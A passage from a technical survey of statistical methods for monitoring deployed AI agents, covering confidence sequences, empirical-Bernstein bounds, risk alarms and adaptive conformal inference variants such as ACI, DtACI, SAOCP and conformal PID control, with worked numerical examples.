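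An empirical-Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the data and keeps the guarantee. Howard and colleagues add up the squared differences between each outcome and the average of all earlier outcomes. If V is that sum, or 1 if the sum is smaller, their 95% confidence sequence is the current average plus or minus

[1.7√(V(ln ln(2V) + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln(2V) + 13]/n

With 100 incidents in 10,000 sessions, V is about 99 and the bound extends 0.58 percentage points on either side of the observed 1% rate. About a third of that distance comes from the last two terms, whose share shrinks as incidents accumulate. With no incidents, V stays at 1 and the upper bound is 0.15%, slightly above the uniform mixture's 0.12%. Howard and colleagues also offer a version that may be tighter but needs a numerical solver.

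| 95% bound after 100 incidents in 10,000 sessions | Valid at | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval | one look, approximately | 0.80% to 1.20% |
| Hoeffding interval | one look | 0% to 2.4% |
| Confidence sequence that ignores the variance | every look | 0% to 3.1% |
| Uniform mixture | every look | 0.64% to 1.48% |
| Empirical-Bernstein, formula above | every look | 0.42% to 1.58% |

For rare incidents, an interval's width depends more on whether it uses the variance than on how many looks it covers. The uniform mixture interval covers every look and is still less than a third as wide as the untruncated Hoeffding interval for one look.

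*Confidence Horizons* also discusses asymptotic confidence sequences, which extend the textbook approximation to continuous checking. They are risky for a new agent with few incidents, because the approximation improves only as data accumulate.

### What the bound covers when the rate changes

The uniform mixture and the betting bounds assume that the rate is constant. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the betting game against a candidate rate m is fair for every betting strategy exactly when each session's expected outcome, given all earlier sessions, is m. Once the agent's rate has risen from 1% to 4%, no candidate meets this condition over the whole record, so the guarantee no longer applies to any candidate.

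The empirical-Bernstein bound doesn't require a constant rate or independent sessions. It bounds the running risk, which is the average over sessions so far of each session's probability of an incident, given everything that came before it. On day 110 the bound runs from about 0.7% to 1.9%. This range excludes the current rate of 4%, but the guarantee still holds because it applies to the running risk.

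The running risk is an average over all sessions, so the quiet days keep it low for a while after the rate rises. If the record contains N sessions at the old rate p and the new rate is q, the running risk reaches a limit c after N(c − p)/(q − c) further sessions. For a limit of 1.5% in the running example, this is 10,000 × 0.5/2.5, or 2,000 sessions, which takes the auditors 20 days. The delay is proportional to the length of the quiet record, so it would have been 200 days if the rate had risen after 1,000 days instead of 100.

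An alarm takes longer still, because it sounds only when the lower bound passes the limit. If the incident counts match their averages, the empirical-Bernstein lower bound passes 1.5% about 57 days after the rise. A uniform mixture started afresh on day 101 would exclude 1.5% after about five days. But the operator doesn't know that the rate changed on day 101, and finding out when to restart is a change-detection problem.

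When the rate can change, the operator also cannot use the popular method of tightening the bound by reporting the overlap of all the intervals so far. That method suits a constant rate, because every interval should then contain the same number, but the overlap can never widen. If the auditors used it with the empirical-Bernstein bound, the upper limit could never rise above its day-100 value of 1.58%, and the running risk would pass that limit 24 days after the rate rose. A bound on the running risk must therefore be free to widen and move. An empty overlap is still useful, because it is strong evidence that the rate has not been constant.

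The running risk is a sensible target for an operator who has to show that the agent's total number of incidents since release has stayed within a set limit. But it can be months out of date for an operator deciding whether the agent is safe to use today.

### Alarms for deployed models

The use of confidence sequences to track the risk of a deployed model goes back to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They wanted an alarm that ignores harmless changes in the data and responds only when the model performs noticeably worse. Their rule compares two bounds:

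1. Before release, compute an upper bound on the model's risk from a labeled test sample of fixed size.
2. After release, update a lower confidence sequence for the running risk as labels arrive.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

If the running risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The operator can replace the first bound with a fixed limit, such as an incident rate of 1.5%.

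In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, bounds that use the variance detected harm sooner, as the widths above suggest. On data from a constant distribution, the betting bound was tighter than the empirical-Bernstein bound only for small samples, so an operator who chooses the empirical-Bernstein bound because it tolerates a changing rate seems to give up little. When the data drifted in steps of 200 observations, only the empirical-Bernstein bound remained valid, and it consistently detected the harmful increase.

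They then tested image classifiers on clean and distorted pictures. For handwritten digits, the alarm was set for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Shifted and otherwise geometrically transformed images consistently set it off, though people would probably find these the easiest to read, while blurred images and images with a zigzag line across them did not. In a second test, the model gave sets of possible labels for photographs. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerated 5 points. The distortion was present from the first batch in each run, so these experiments don't show how long the alarm would take to detect a distortion that began after a long quiet period.

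Podkopaev and Ramdas argue against simply testing whether the data have changed. In their simulations, conformal test martingales, which measure evidence against exchangeability, responded similarly to harmless and harmful slow drifts. They also failed to detect a harmful shift present from the start, because the shifted data were exchangeable among themselves. A bound on the running risk avoids these problems because it measures performance against a fixed standard.

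The method requires someone to find out whether the model was right in at least some cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces human labeling by having a language model score every case and using selected human audits to correct the bias in its scores. The paper's confidence sequences also allow for late audit results.

### Monitoring predictions

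Some monitors can get feedback without auditors by predicting what the system will do next and comparing the prediction with what it does. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor. The paper uses "alignment" to mean how well a probabilistic model of a system predicts the system's behaviour, not whether the system follows human values. The monitor scores every prediction, for example by its squared error, and puts an empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence around the average expected score so far. It stores three numbers, whatever the length of the record, and each update took about a quarter of a millisecond even with a million possible outcomes.

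A second version bounds the average difference in score between two models that predict the same stream. The company could use it to choose between two forecasters of the hourly risk score. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight standard test systems, comparing deliberately corrupted models with several reference models. When they inverted the model's probabilities, the monitor identified the worse model after 29 to 78 observations on average. With milder random noise it took between 63 and 562, and in four of the 32 comparisons it had not identified the worse model after 1,000.

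Anyone who adapts this monitor to rare incidents should check two details of the printed algorithm. The update of the average divides the old total, but not the new score, by the number of observations. The width formula takes the logarithm of zero when the accumulated variance is at its minimum of 1, where it would stay as long as no incidents occurred. The formula from Howard and colleagues avoids this problem.

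A score averaged over all predictions can also hide errors that cancel out. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. The model puts the chance that a move succeeds between 65% and 85%, but a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. If the agent chooses each direction equally often, 75% of its moves succeed, the middle of the predicted range. A monitor that only compares predicted probabilities with how often the outcomes occur will never detect the wind. Similarly, the coding agent could become more dangerous on database tasks and safer on all others while its overall incident rate stayed at 1%.

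Their own monitor bets at odds that are fair for every probability in the expected range. When the agent moves right, the monitor could multiply its wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even at the highest success rate the model allows, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.995, so the false-alarm guarantee holds. If the agent always moved right in the windy world, the monitor's wealth would reach 20 times its initial value after about 67 steps. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for models of this kind, any monitor with a valid false-alarm guarantee can be matched by a betting monitor that raises the alarm at least as early on every record the model allows.

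The speed then depends on what information the bets use. When the agent moved left 90% of the time, a bettor who knew about the wind needed about 130 steps on average to raise the alarm. Monitors that had to learn took longer:

| Information used for the bets | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| Success rate of each move in each cell, learned separately | 2,100 |
| Predicted probabilities only | 1,200 |
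| Predicted probabilities and the agent's position | 350 |

The figure for predicted probabilities comes from an adapted version of the 2025 monitor, which Henzinger and colleagues designed to estimate a score rather than to raise alarms. In a wider test of 925 cases across 23 environments, adding informative features greatly reduced the number of undetected mismatches. An operator who knows which tasks or permissions are likely to cause trouble can use that knowledge in the bets without weakening the guarantee, as long as the rule for each bet uses only information available before the outcome.

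## Adaptive conformal inference for the next observation

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), the method of Gibbs and Candès, adjusts each interval according to whether the previous one missed. The operator of the company's hourly risk monitor can check this after each hour, whereas the average that a confidence sequence bounds is never observed directly.

### The update, step by step

ACI replaces the fixed target miss rate α of split conformal prediction with a working miss rate αₜ that changes every hour. The working rate usually starts at the target, so α₁ = α. In hour t, the monitor does the following:

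1. Compute the nonconformity scores of past forecasts, for example their absolute errors.
2. Find the smallest number that is at least as large as a share 1 − αₜ of those scores.
3. Forecast the hour, then add and subtract that number to get the interval. If αₜ is below 0, the interval is unlimited, and if αₜ is above 1, it is empty.
4. When the hour ends, set errₜ to 1 if the actual value fell outside the interval and to 0 if it fell inside.
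5. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ (gamma) sets how far the working rate αₜ moves. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. A lower αₜ selects a larger past error and so widens the interval. Nine successes offset one miss, so αₜ returns to its starting value when exactly one hour in ten is a miss.

Suppose the monitor has 1,000 past errors and, to keep the example simple, adds no new ones:

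| Hour | αₜ | Past error added and subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900th smallest | miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 905th smallest | hit |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 904th smallest | hit |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 904th smallest | miss |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 908th smallest | |

A single miss hardly changes the interval. Ten misses in a row from the start would lower αₜ to 0.055, and the monitor would then use the 945th smallest error.

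In practice, the past errors would usually come from a moving window, and the operator would regularly refit the forecaster on recent data, as Gibbs and Candès recommend. They also tried replacing errₜ in the update with a weighted average of recent misses, which made the working rate move more smoothly but gave almost identical results.

### Moving the threshold directly

A simpler version skips the ranking of past errors and adjusts the threshold itself, which for absolute errors is the distance from the forecast to either end of the interval. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call this quantile tracking. If qₜ is the threshold in hour t, the update is

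qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α)

The step size η (eta) has the same units as the score. With a threshold of 0.060 and η = 0.01, a miss raises the threshold to 0.069 and a success lowers it to 0.059. When the errors come from a stable distribution, these movements balance at the threshold that 10% of errors exceed. Below that level, misses are more common and push the threshold up, and above it, successes gradually bring it down.

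ACI is quantile tracking applied to the ranks of the errors instead of their sizes. A rank expressed as a fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so ACI's long-run guarantee holds even if errors can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee for quantile tracking requires errors to have an upper limit, though the operator doesn't need to know it. But quantile tracking never produces an infinite interval, while ACI does whenever αₜ falls below 0.

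### Why the share of misses approaches the target

Gibbs and Candès prove that ACI has long-run coverage for every possible sequence of observations. The proof has two steps.

First, αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves it by less than γ. When αₜ is below 0, the interval is unlimited and cannot miss, so the next update raises αₜ. It can therefore fall below 0 only in a single step from 0 or higher, which leaves it above −γ. When αₜ is above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers αₜ, and the same reasoning keeps it below 1 + γ.

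Second, add up the updates. Let M be the number of misses in the first T hours and A the working miss rate after them. Each hour added γα and each miss subtracted γ, so

A = α₁ + γ(αT − M)

and therefore

M/T − α = (α₁ − A)/(γT)

The left side is the gap between the actual share of misses and the target. Because A lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the gap is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

in either direction. This bound shrinks to zero as T grows, which completes the proof. At no point does the argument use a probability distribution, an accurate forecaster or a stable agent. It requires only that the monitor finds out about each miss before the next update.

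With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 hours (about six weeks) and 1.8 points after 10,000 hours (about 14 months).

These figures overstate how far misses can exceed the expected number, which is the error that matters most for safety. The 181 applies when the intervals are too wide and miss too rarely, so that αₜ climbs to the top of its range. When the intervals miss too often, αₜ can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005, which allows at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 more misses than expected. After 1,000 hours the share of misses is therefore at most 12.1%, and after 10,000 hours it lies between 8.2% and 10.2%.

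The equation also makes αₜ a running count of excess misses, since each 0.005 below its starting value represents one miss more than expected. If αₜ is 0.06 after 1,000 hours, there have been eight more misses than the expected 100.

Gibbs and Candès argue that, without assumptions about the starting value, the bound can't be made much better soon after the start. Suppose the past errors are somewhat too small, so the intervals miss 10% of the time only when αₜ is 0.02. To move αₜ from 0.1 to 0.02, ACI needs 16 misses beyond the 10% target, however the data arrive.

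The same proof works for quantile tracking. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) restates the bound, which is (B + η)/(ηT) if errors lie between 0 and B and the threshold starts in that range. For the risk score, errors cannot exceed 1, so η = 0.01 gives a bound of 101/T. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and colleagues) describes the proof as an envelope around the target that narrows over time. Once the threshold leaves the range of possible errors, the next interval is certain to cover or certain to miss, which pushes the share of misses back towards the target.

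### Single hours, long stretches and subgroups

A guarantee of long-run coverage does not limit the chance of a miss in any particular hour. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in their paper on quantile tracking that, without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing coverage in a given hour would require an infinite interval.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe the difference as "gap of average versus average of gaps". For the worthless monitor that gives nine unlimited intervals and then an empty one, the gap of the average is zero. But its chance of a miss is 10 points too low in nine hours and 90 points too high in the tenth, so the average of the gaps is 18 points. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a more alarming example, in which the intervals have maximum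 width for the first 90% of the record and zero width for the rest. Over 10,000 hours, an operator would see 9,000 hours without a miss and then as many as 1,000 misses in a row.

ACI reacts to misses, so it cannot fail in quite this way, but it can still perform badly for a long time. Starting from αₜ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, it can miss 23 times in a row before the interval becomes unlimited. After 200 hours without a miss, αₜ has risen to 0.2 and the interval has narrowed, so 45 consecutive misses are possible. Over a window of 500 hours, or about three weeks, the proof only guarantees that the share of misses is within 40 percentage points of the target, because αₜ could start the window near the top of its range and end it near the bottom. ACI's recovery time after a jump depends on the step size γ and the size of the jump.

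ACI doesn't guarantee coverage within subgroups either. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, note that ACI chooses its threshold without using any information about the current case. Its misses could therefore all occur while the coding agent has write access to production servers.

The simplest remedy is to run a separate copy of ACI for the hours with write access. The bound of 181/T then applies to those hours, but T counts only them. If they make up a tenth of the record, 10,000 hours of monitoring include 1,000 of them, and the bound is still about 18 percentage points.

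Separate copies don't work well when groups overlap, for example when some write-access hours are also night hours. Ramalingam and colleagues extend quantile tracking to this case. Each group has its own number, and the threshold for an hour is the sum of the numbers for its groups. The monitor raises those numbers after a miss and lowers them slightly after a success. They prove that the excess or shortfall of misses in each group grows at most in proportion to √T, so its share of the record shrinks to zero for any group that keeps occurring regularly. In their experiments, the numbers grew much more slowly than the proof allows, and coverage reached the target faster than with an earlier method for overlapping groups. The operator has to define the groups in advance, and the monitor must identify which ones apply before it issues the interval.

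### The cost of ACI when nothing changes

If the errors are independent and always come from the same distribution, split conformal prediction works better from hour to hour than ACI with a constant step size. Its chance of a miss approaches 10% as the record grows, while ACI's keeps changing because every observation moves αₜ.

Gui and colleagues prove that part of this drawback is unavoidable. Even with perfect intervals, which miss with a probability of exactly 10% in every hour, the number of misses after 10,000 hours would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000), or 30. About a quarter of such records would have more than 21 misses above the expected 1,000, and 21 is the maximum excess that ACI allows in the running example. To stay within this limit, ACI has to widen some intervals that were already correct.

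In their theorem, a guarantee with exponent β (beta) requires the gap between the share of misses and the target to be at most a constant times T^(−β). Up to β = 1/2, a method can satisfy the guarantee on every possible sequence and still match the hourly accuracy of split conformal prediction on stable data, apart from a constant factor. Above 1/2, the hourly errors must add up to at least order T^β. ACI with a constant step size has β = 1, the strictest case, so its average hourly error does not shrink to zero as T grows.

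The method that achieves this optimum issues the ordinary split conformal interval unless one more miss or success would take the count outside its permitted range. In that case it issues an unlimited or an empty interval. In simulations of 250,000 steps on stable data, this method stayed closer to the ideal intervals than quantile tracking with shrinking steps at all three values of β tested. The paper leaves drifting data as an open problem. After a lasting change, the method would restore the count by issuing unlimited or empty intervals, which would be of little use to an operator.

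### What a model of the changes adds

To draw conclusions about single hours, Gibbs and Candès assume a hidden Markov model. The environment is in one of several unobserved states, such as "routine work" or "large migration", and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Within a state, observations are independent and follow a fixed distribution. They also assume that the forecaster and the set of past errors stay fixed, and that ACI has been running long enough for its starting value not to matter.

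Each state then has an ideal working rate α*, at which the interval misses with a probability of exactly α. ACI tries to follow α* as the state changes. If D is the average change in α* from one hour to the next, the theorem states that

average of (miss probability − α)² ≤ L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2

L measures how steeply the miss probability responds to αₜ, and it equals 1 when the past errors describe the current state perfectly. The first term is the error from lagging behind a moving target, and it falls as the step size γ grows. The second term comes from αₜ constantly moving and rises with γ, so choosing γ means balancing the two errors.

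With L = 1, γ = 0.005 and no changes, the right side is 0.0025, so the root-mean-square gap between the miss probability and the 10% target is at most 5 percentage points. If α* moves by 0.05 once every 1,000 hours on average, the bound rises to more than 11 points. That is larger than the target miss rate and too loose to print on a dashboard, but the bound does show that the error stays small when changes are small or rare.

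A second theorem concerns how misses cluster in this model. ACI spreads misses out because each one widens the next interval, making another miss less likely. But misses can still accumulate if the environment stays for a long time in a state where forecasts are unusually poor. How far the average miss rate strays from the target depends on which effect is stronger.

The paper presents the assumptions as unlikely to hold exactly in any real setting, and its own experiments depart from them by refitting the forecaster as new data arrive. An operator can use the theorem to understand how ACI behaves, but only the long-run coverage guarantee carries over to a real monitor without further checks.

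### The original test on stock volatility

Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on stock-market volatility, which they defined as the square of the day-to-day relative change in a stock's opening price. Every day they fitted GARCH(1,1) to the last 1,250 trading days, or about five years. This standard model predicts the variance of returns from the previous day's variance and volatility. The nonconformity score was the forecast's error divided by the forecast. They set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.005, and compared ACI with the same procedure at a constant αₜ of 0.1.

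They judged both methods by local coverage over 500 trading days. If misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time, local coverage would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points and would mostly lie between 87% and 93%. For the four stocks in their main results, ACI's local coverage always stayed within the variation that independent misses would produce. The method with a constant αₜ strayed far from 90% and failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. That method also took its past errors from a moving five-year window, so the moving window alone was not enough to keep up with the crisis.

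These four were chosen from 12 stocks and indices because the constant setting clearly failed on them. The comparison therefore shows how badly a constant setting can fail, but not how often it does. ACI performed well on all 12.

ACI's local coverage swung much further from 90% when the score was the plain error instead of the error divided by the forecast. Plain errors are much smaller in calm years than in a crisis, so αₜ had much further to move. A larger step size only partly solved the problem. This is a reason to divide each of the risk monitor's errors by the typical error for that kind of hour, so that the difference between night and noon doesn't look like a change in the agent.

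In their second test, they predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order of reporting on election night. With a constant αₜ, local coverage, averaged over 300 counties, dropped sharply whenever the results moved to a new time zone. ACI kept it near 90%, with deviations similar to those that independent misses would produce.

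*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) returned to the volatility problem for the stocks of Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae. It compared a constant αₜ with newer methods, including DtACI, a version of ACI that tunes its own step size. It also compared DtACI's misses with ideal, independent ones and called DtACI's local coverage "in some sense unimprovable".

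### A change that left the fixed bound too wide

Researchers have since used ACI to monitor AI systems. Gao and colleagues applied it to their hourly scores for AI agents, where it widened the intervals after a software release. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) used it in a case where the bound needed to narrow.

Green SARC is a system for controlling what AI agents spend. Before an agent acts, a component called the gate predicts how many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) the action will use. The gate adds a safety margin to this prediction to get an upper bound, and allows the action only if the bound fits the remaining budget. The bound is one-sided because only unexpectedly high token use can break the budget. A miss is an action that uses more tokens than its upper bound.

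Besanson tested the bounds on 42,028 replies from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, using only token counts. In the first test, which involved no deliberate change, a margin based on the normal distribution covered only 92% of costs at a target of 95%, because the errors were skewed. Split conformal prediction stayed within half a percentage point of every target. Each conversation went entirely into either the calibration set or the test set, because splitting conversations between the two would have slightly inflated the measured coverage.

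The second test used short conversations (12,714 replies) for calibration and long ones (29,314 replies) for testing. The fixed conformal bound covered 98.8% of costs, against a target of 90%. ACI with a step size of 0.02 lowered coverage to 90.0%.

The fixed bound thus failed by being too wide. It would have broken few budgets, but the gate would have rejected actions that fit within them, "needlessly rejecting work", as the paper puts it. An operator who checks only for too many misses would not notice this. ACI corrected the problem because each success raises αₜ a little, which narrows the bound even when there are no misses.

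The 90.0% figure is weaker evidence for ACI than it looks. If αₜ started at 0.1 and moved after each of the 29,314 replies, the long-run guarantee limits the overall gap between actual and target coverage to 0.92/(0.02 × 29,314), or 0.16 points, whatever the data. The experiment is more informative about the fixed bound, because no theorem determined the size or direction of its error in advance. The experiment also covers only one change and one step size.

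The test also used a record that included the cost of every reply. A working gate never receives the cost of an action it rejected, so the update would have no feedback in the cases where the bound may have been too wide.

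## Choosing how quickly the bounds respond

ACI's long-run guarantee holds for every positive step size, so it doesn't justify preferring the 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used on stock volatility to Besanson's 0.02. If anything, the guarantee is stronger for large steps, because the permitted gap between the share of misses and the target shrinks as γ grows. But large steps soon lead to infinite intervals. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, two misses in a row push the working rate from 0.1 to below zero, which makes the next interval infinite. In their paper on quantile tracking, Angelopoulos and colleagues used that step size to forecast Amazon's daily opening share price. ACI's local coverage stayed very close to 90%, but it achieved this by frequently issuing infinite intervals.

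A fixed step also makes intervals wider on average when nothing changes. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for ACI's average interval width when errors are exchangeable. For normally distributed errors and a 10% target, ACI's intervals are on average about 0.3% wider at γ = 0.005, and 1.6% wider at γ = 0.03, than intervals from a constant working rate.

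Correlated errors can reverse the comparison. In one of their simulations, each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus some noise. Intervals with a constant working rate covered only 72.6% of 500 observations, against 90% for ACI with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. The step size that gave the shortest intervals was zero for uncorrelated errors, rose with moderate correlation and fell again when the correlation was very strong. An operator would need to know a lot about the stream to pick the right step size in advance.

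### Steps that shrink over time

One alternative is to start with large steps and shrink them over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) analyses quantile tracking with a step ηₜ that depends on the hour t. The main experiments used ηₜ = t^(−0.6), which reduces the step to about 1/16 of its initial size by t = 100 and about 1/250 by t = 10,000.

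Suppose the hourly risk monitor starts with a step of 0.1 and shrinks it in this way. A change in the agent then makes the errors larger, so the threshold has to climb from 0.06 to 0.10. With a fixed step of 0.01, that takes five misses in a row. With the shrinking step, it takes eight misses if the change comes at hour 100, but about 112 if it comes at hour 10,000. The monitor could reset the step to a larger value whenever a detector reports a change.

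Two guarantees hold for shrinking steps. The first covers any data whatsoever. If errors lie between 0 and B and the step never increases, the share of misses after T hours differs from α by at most

(B + η₁)/(η_T T)

With steps proportional to t^(−0.6), this bound shrinks like T^(−0.4), much more slowly than the 1/T rate for a fixed step. For risk scores, where B is 1, the bound in the example above is 28 percentage points after 10,000 hours (about 14 months), compared with 1 point for a fixed step of 0.01. If the errors never exceed 0.2, the 28-point bound falls to 7.5 points, which is still a weak guarantee after that much time.

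In exchange, the operator gets the second guarantee. When observations are independent and always come from the same distribution, the threshold converges to the ideal one, and the chance of a miss in each hour converges to α. For this to hold, the steps must add up to infinity, so that the threshold can reach the right level from any starting point, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the random movements die out. Steps of t^(−0.6) meet both conditions. The result also holds if the operator keeps retraining the forecaster, as long as the distribution of its errors stabilizes.

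### Why a fixed step never settles

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that a fixed step cannot have this second property. Even with independent data and an unchanging forecaster, the monitor will issue infinitely many intervals that are certain to miss and infinitely many that are certain to cover. In ACI, these are the empty and unlimited intervals, respectively. In quantile tracking, the intervals that are certain to cover have a finite width larger than any possible error.

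The proof relies on long runs of misses. Each miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α), so a long enough run lifts it past the largest possible error, wherever it started. If the data are independent and intervals always have some chance of missing, such runs will keep occurring. Runs of successes push the threshold below zero in the same way.

An event that happens "infinitely often" can be too rare to matter in practice. With η = 0.01 and errors as large as 1, a threshold starting at 0.06 rises past the largest error only after 105 consecutive misses, which no real monitor will see by chance. With η = 0.05 and errors of at most 0.2, four consecutive misses are enough. The operator should therefore compare the step size η with the range of the errors before considering the theorem.

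The experiments tested a fixed step of 0.05 and a shrinking step on electricity demand in New South Wales and on 45,000 shuffled photographs. Both brought long-run coverage close to 90%. The fixed step looked better over rolling windows of 1,000 observations, where its coverage stayed closer to 90% than that of even the best constant threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, in which the fixed step produces intervals that are much too wide after a chance run of misses. If misses were independent, coverage over 1,000 observations would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. A monitor whose local coverage is much steadier than that is probably keeping it steady by changing the interval widths erratically.

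In another test, on about 3,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, the shrinking step cut the squared error of the threshold by about a fifth, and the share of unlimited intervals fell from 1.1% to 0.7%.

### Running several speeds at once

An operator who can't choose a speed can run several copies of ACI side by side and give most weight to those that have done best. This needs a way to score a copy in a single hour. The usual choice is the pinball loss, which penalises an interval for being too narrow or too wide. Let βₜ be the largest working rate at which the interval would still have contained the outcome. A copy with working rate αₜ then loses

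- α(βₜ − αₜ) if its interval covered the outcome
- (1 − α)(αₜ − βₜ) if it missed.

Suppose α is 0.1 and βₜ turns out to be 0.04. A copy at 0.10 has a loss of 0.054 because its bounds missed, while a copy at 0.02 has a loss of only 0.002 because its bounds were just wider than necessary.

AgACI, the method of Zaffran and colleagues, combines the copies' outputs using weights that fall exponentially with an approximation of each copy's total loss since monitoring began. Since every past hour counts about equally, AgACI can settle on one speed when the stream changes at a steady pace. After a long calm period, however, the fast copies must make up a large accumulated loss before they regain any weight.

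Gibbs and Candès designed DtACI to avoid this, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. Each hour, the monitor does the following:

1. Average the working rates of eight copies of ACI according to their weights, and build the interval from the result. The copies have step sizes of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.128.
2. When the hour ends, multiply each copy's weight by e^(−η × loss).
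3. Take a small fraction σ (sigma) of the total weight and divide it equally among the copies.
4. Update each copy with the ordinary ACI rule, using the misses that its own interval would have had.

Here η is a learning rate for the weights. For a window of 500 hours and α = 0.1, the recommended settings are η ≈ 2.8 and σ = 0.001. Step 3 then gives every copy at least 1/8,000 of the total weight, however badly it has done.

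In a simulation with small shifts, then large ones, then small ones again, DtACI increased its average step size for the large shifts and reduced it afterward. AgACI was slow to increase its step size in the second phase and never reduced it in the third. When there were no shifts, AgACI was slightly more accurate.

DtACI's guarantee covers every window of one length, which the operator chooses. In each window, its average pinball loss exceeds that of the best moving working rate by at most an amount that shrinks as the window lengthens and grows with the distance the best rate moves. This bound is loose. With the settings above, a 500-hour window and no movement in the best rate, it is about 0.1, while an ideal monitor's loss is only 0.045. DtACI guarantees long-run coverage only if η and σ shrink to zero, which would gradually make it more like AgACI. Gibbs and Candès advise against shrinking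 them for most streams and report that constant settings left only a small bias in coverage.

Automatic tuning doesn't always beat a simple schedule. In the M4 test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, DtACI's squared error was more than twice that of the shrinking step, and 3.7% of DtACI's intervals were infinitely wide.

### Copies with limited lifetimes

DtACI's operator has to choose which window length matters. Bhatnagar and colleagues removed this choice in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*. Their method, SAOCP, starts a new copy of a quantile tracker every hour. Each copy's lifetime in hours is a constant times the largest power of two that divides the number of the hour it started. If the constant is 1, the copy from hour 7 lasts one hour, the copy from hour 12 lasts four and the copy from hour 16 lasts sixteen. With that constant, at most 13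 copies are active at hour 10,000.

Each copy divides its step by the square root of the sum of (err − α)² over its lifetime, so new copies take larger steps than older ones. A copy gains weight when its loss is lower than that of the combined threshold, and has no weight if it has done worse than the combined threshold over its lifetime. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), a paper on software for these methods, describes the copies' limited lifetimes as the main difference from AgACI and DtACI, whose copies have different learning rates but can contribute at any time.

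SAOCP is strongly adaptive, meaning its guarantee covers windows of every length at once. In any window of k hours, its total pinball loss exceeds that of the best constant threshold for that window by at most 15D√(k(ln T + 1)), where D is the largest possible error. For the risk score and a 500-hour window in a record of 10,000 hours, this limit averages 2.1 per hour, but the loss in any hour cannot exceed 0.9. The theorem therefore describes how the excess loss grows, but the limit it gives is too large to be useful on a dashboard.

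The coverage guarantee is weaker than ACI's. For a single tracker with this kind of step, the gap between the share of misses and the target shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). The proof for the full method covers only a randomised version and depends on how smoothly the copies' weights change.

Bhatnagar and colleagues tested the methods on the hourly and daily M4 series with three forecasters and measured the largest gap between coverage and the 90% target over any 20 consecutive steps. The table shows this gap in percentage points for two of the six combinations of series and forecaster.

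| Method | Hourly series, boosted trees | Daily series, Prophet forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction, updated online | 25 | 61 |
| DtACI on the ranks of the errors | 18 | 40 |
| DtACI on the errors themselves | 16 | 21 |
| SAOCP | 14 | 17 |

Part of each gap is chance, because coverage over 20 independent observations has a standard deviation of 6.7 points. SAOCP's overall coverage was also somewhat low, between 86% and 88% in all six combinations. The simplest lesson may come from the middle rows, where adjusting the threshold directly, instead of the rank, reduced DtACI's worst gap every time.

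### Conformal PID control

Angelopoulos and colleagues borrow a different idea from engineering. A thermostat or cruise control often uses a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, to the errors accumulated so far and to where the error is heading. Conformal PID control sets the threshold using three corresponding parts:

- **Quantile tracking** responds to the latest miss or success. The authors usually set the step to 0.1 times the largest error in a recent window, so it grows when errors do. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025), whose own update also uses the size of each error, describes a version scaled to the recent range of errors.
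- **Error integration** adds a correction based on x, the number of misses so far minus the expected number. The authors use K tan(x ln t/(Ct)), where K and C are constants. The correction is small while x is small and becomes infinite when x is too large.
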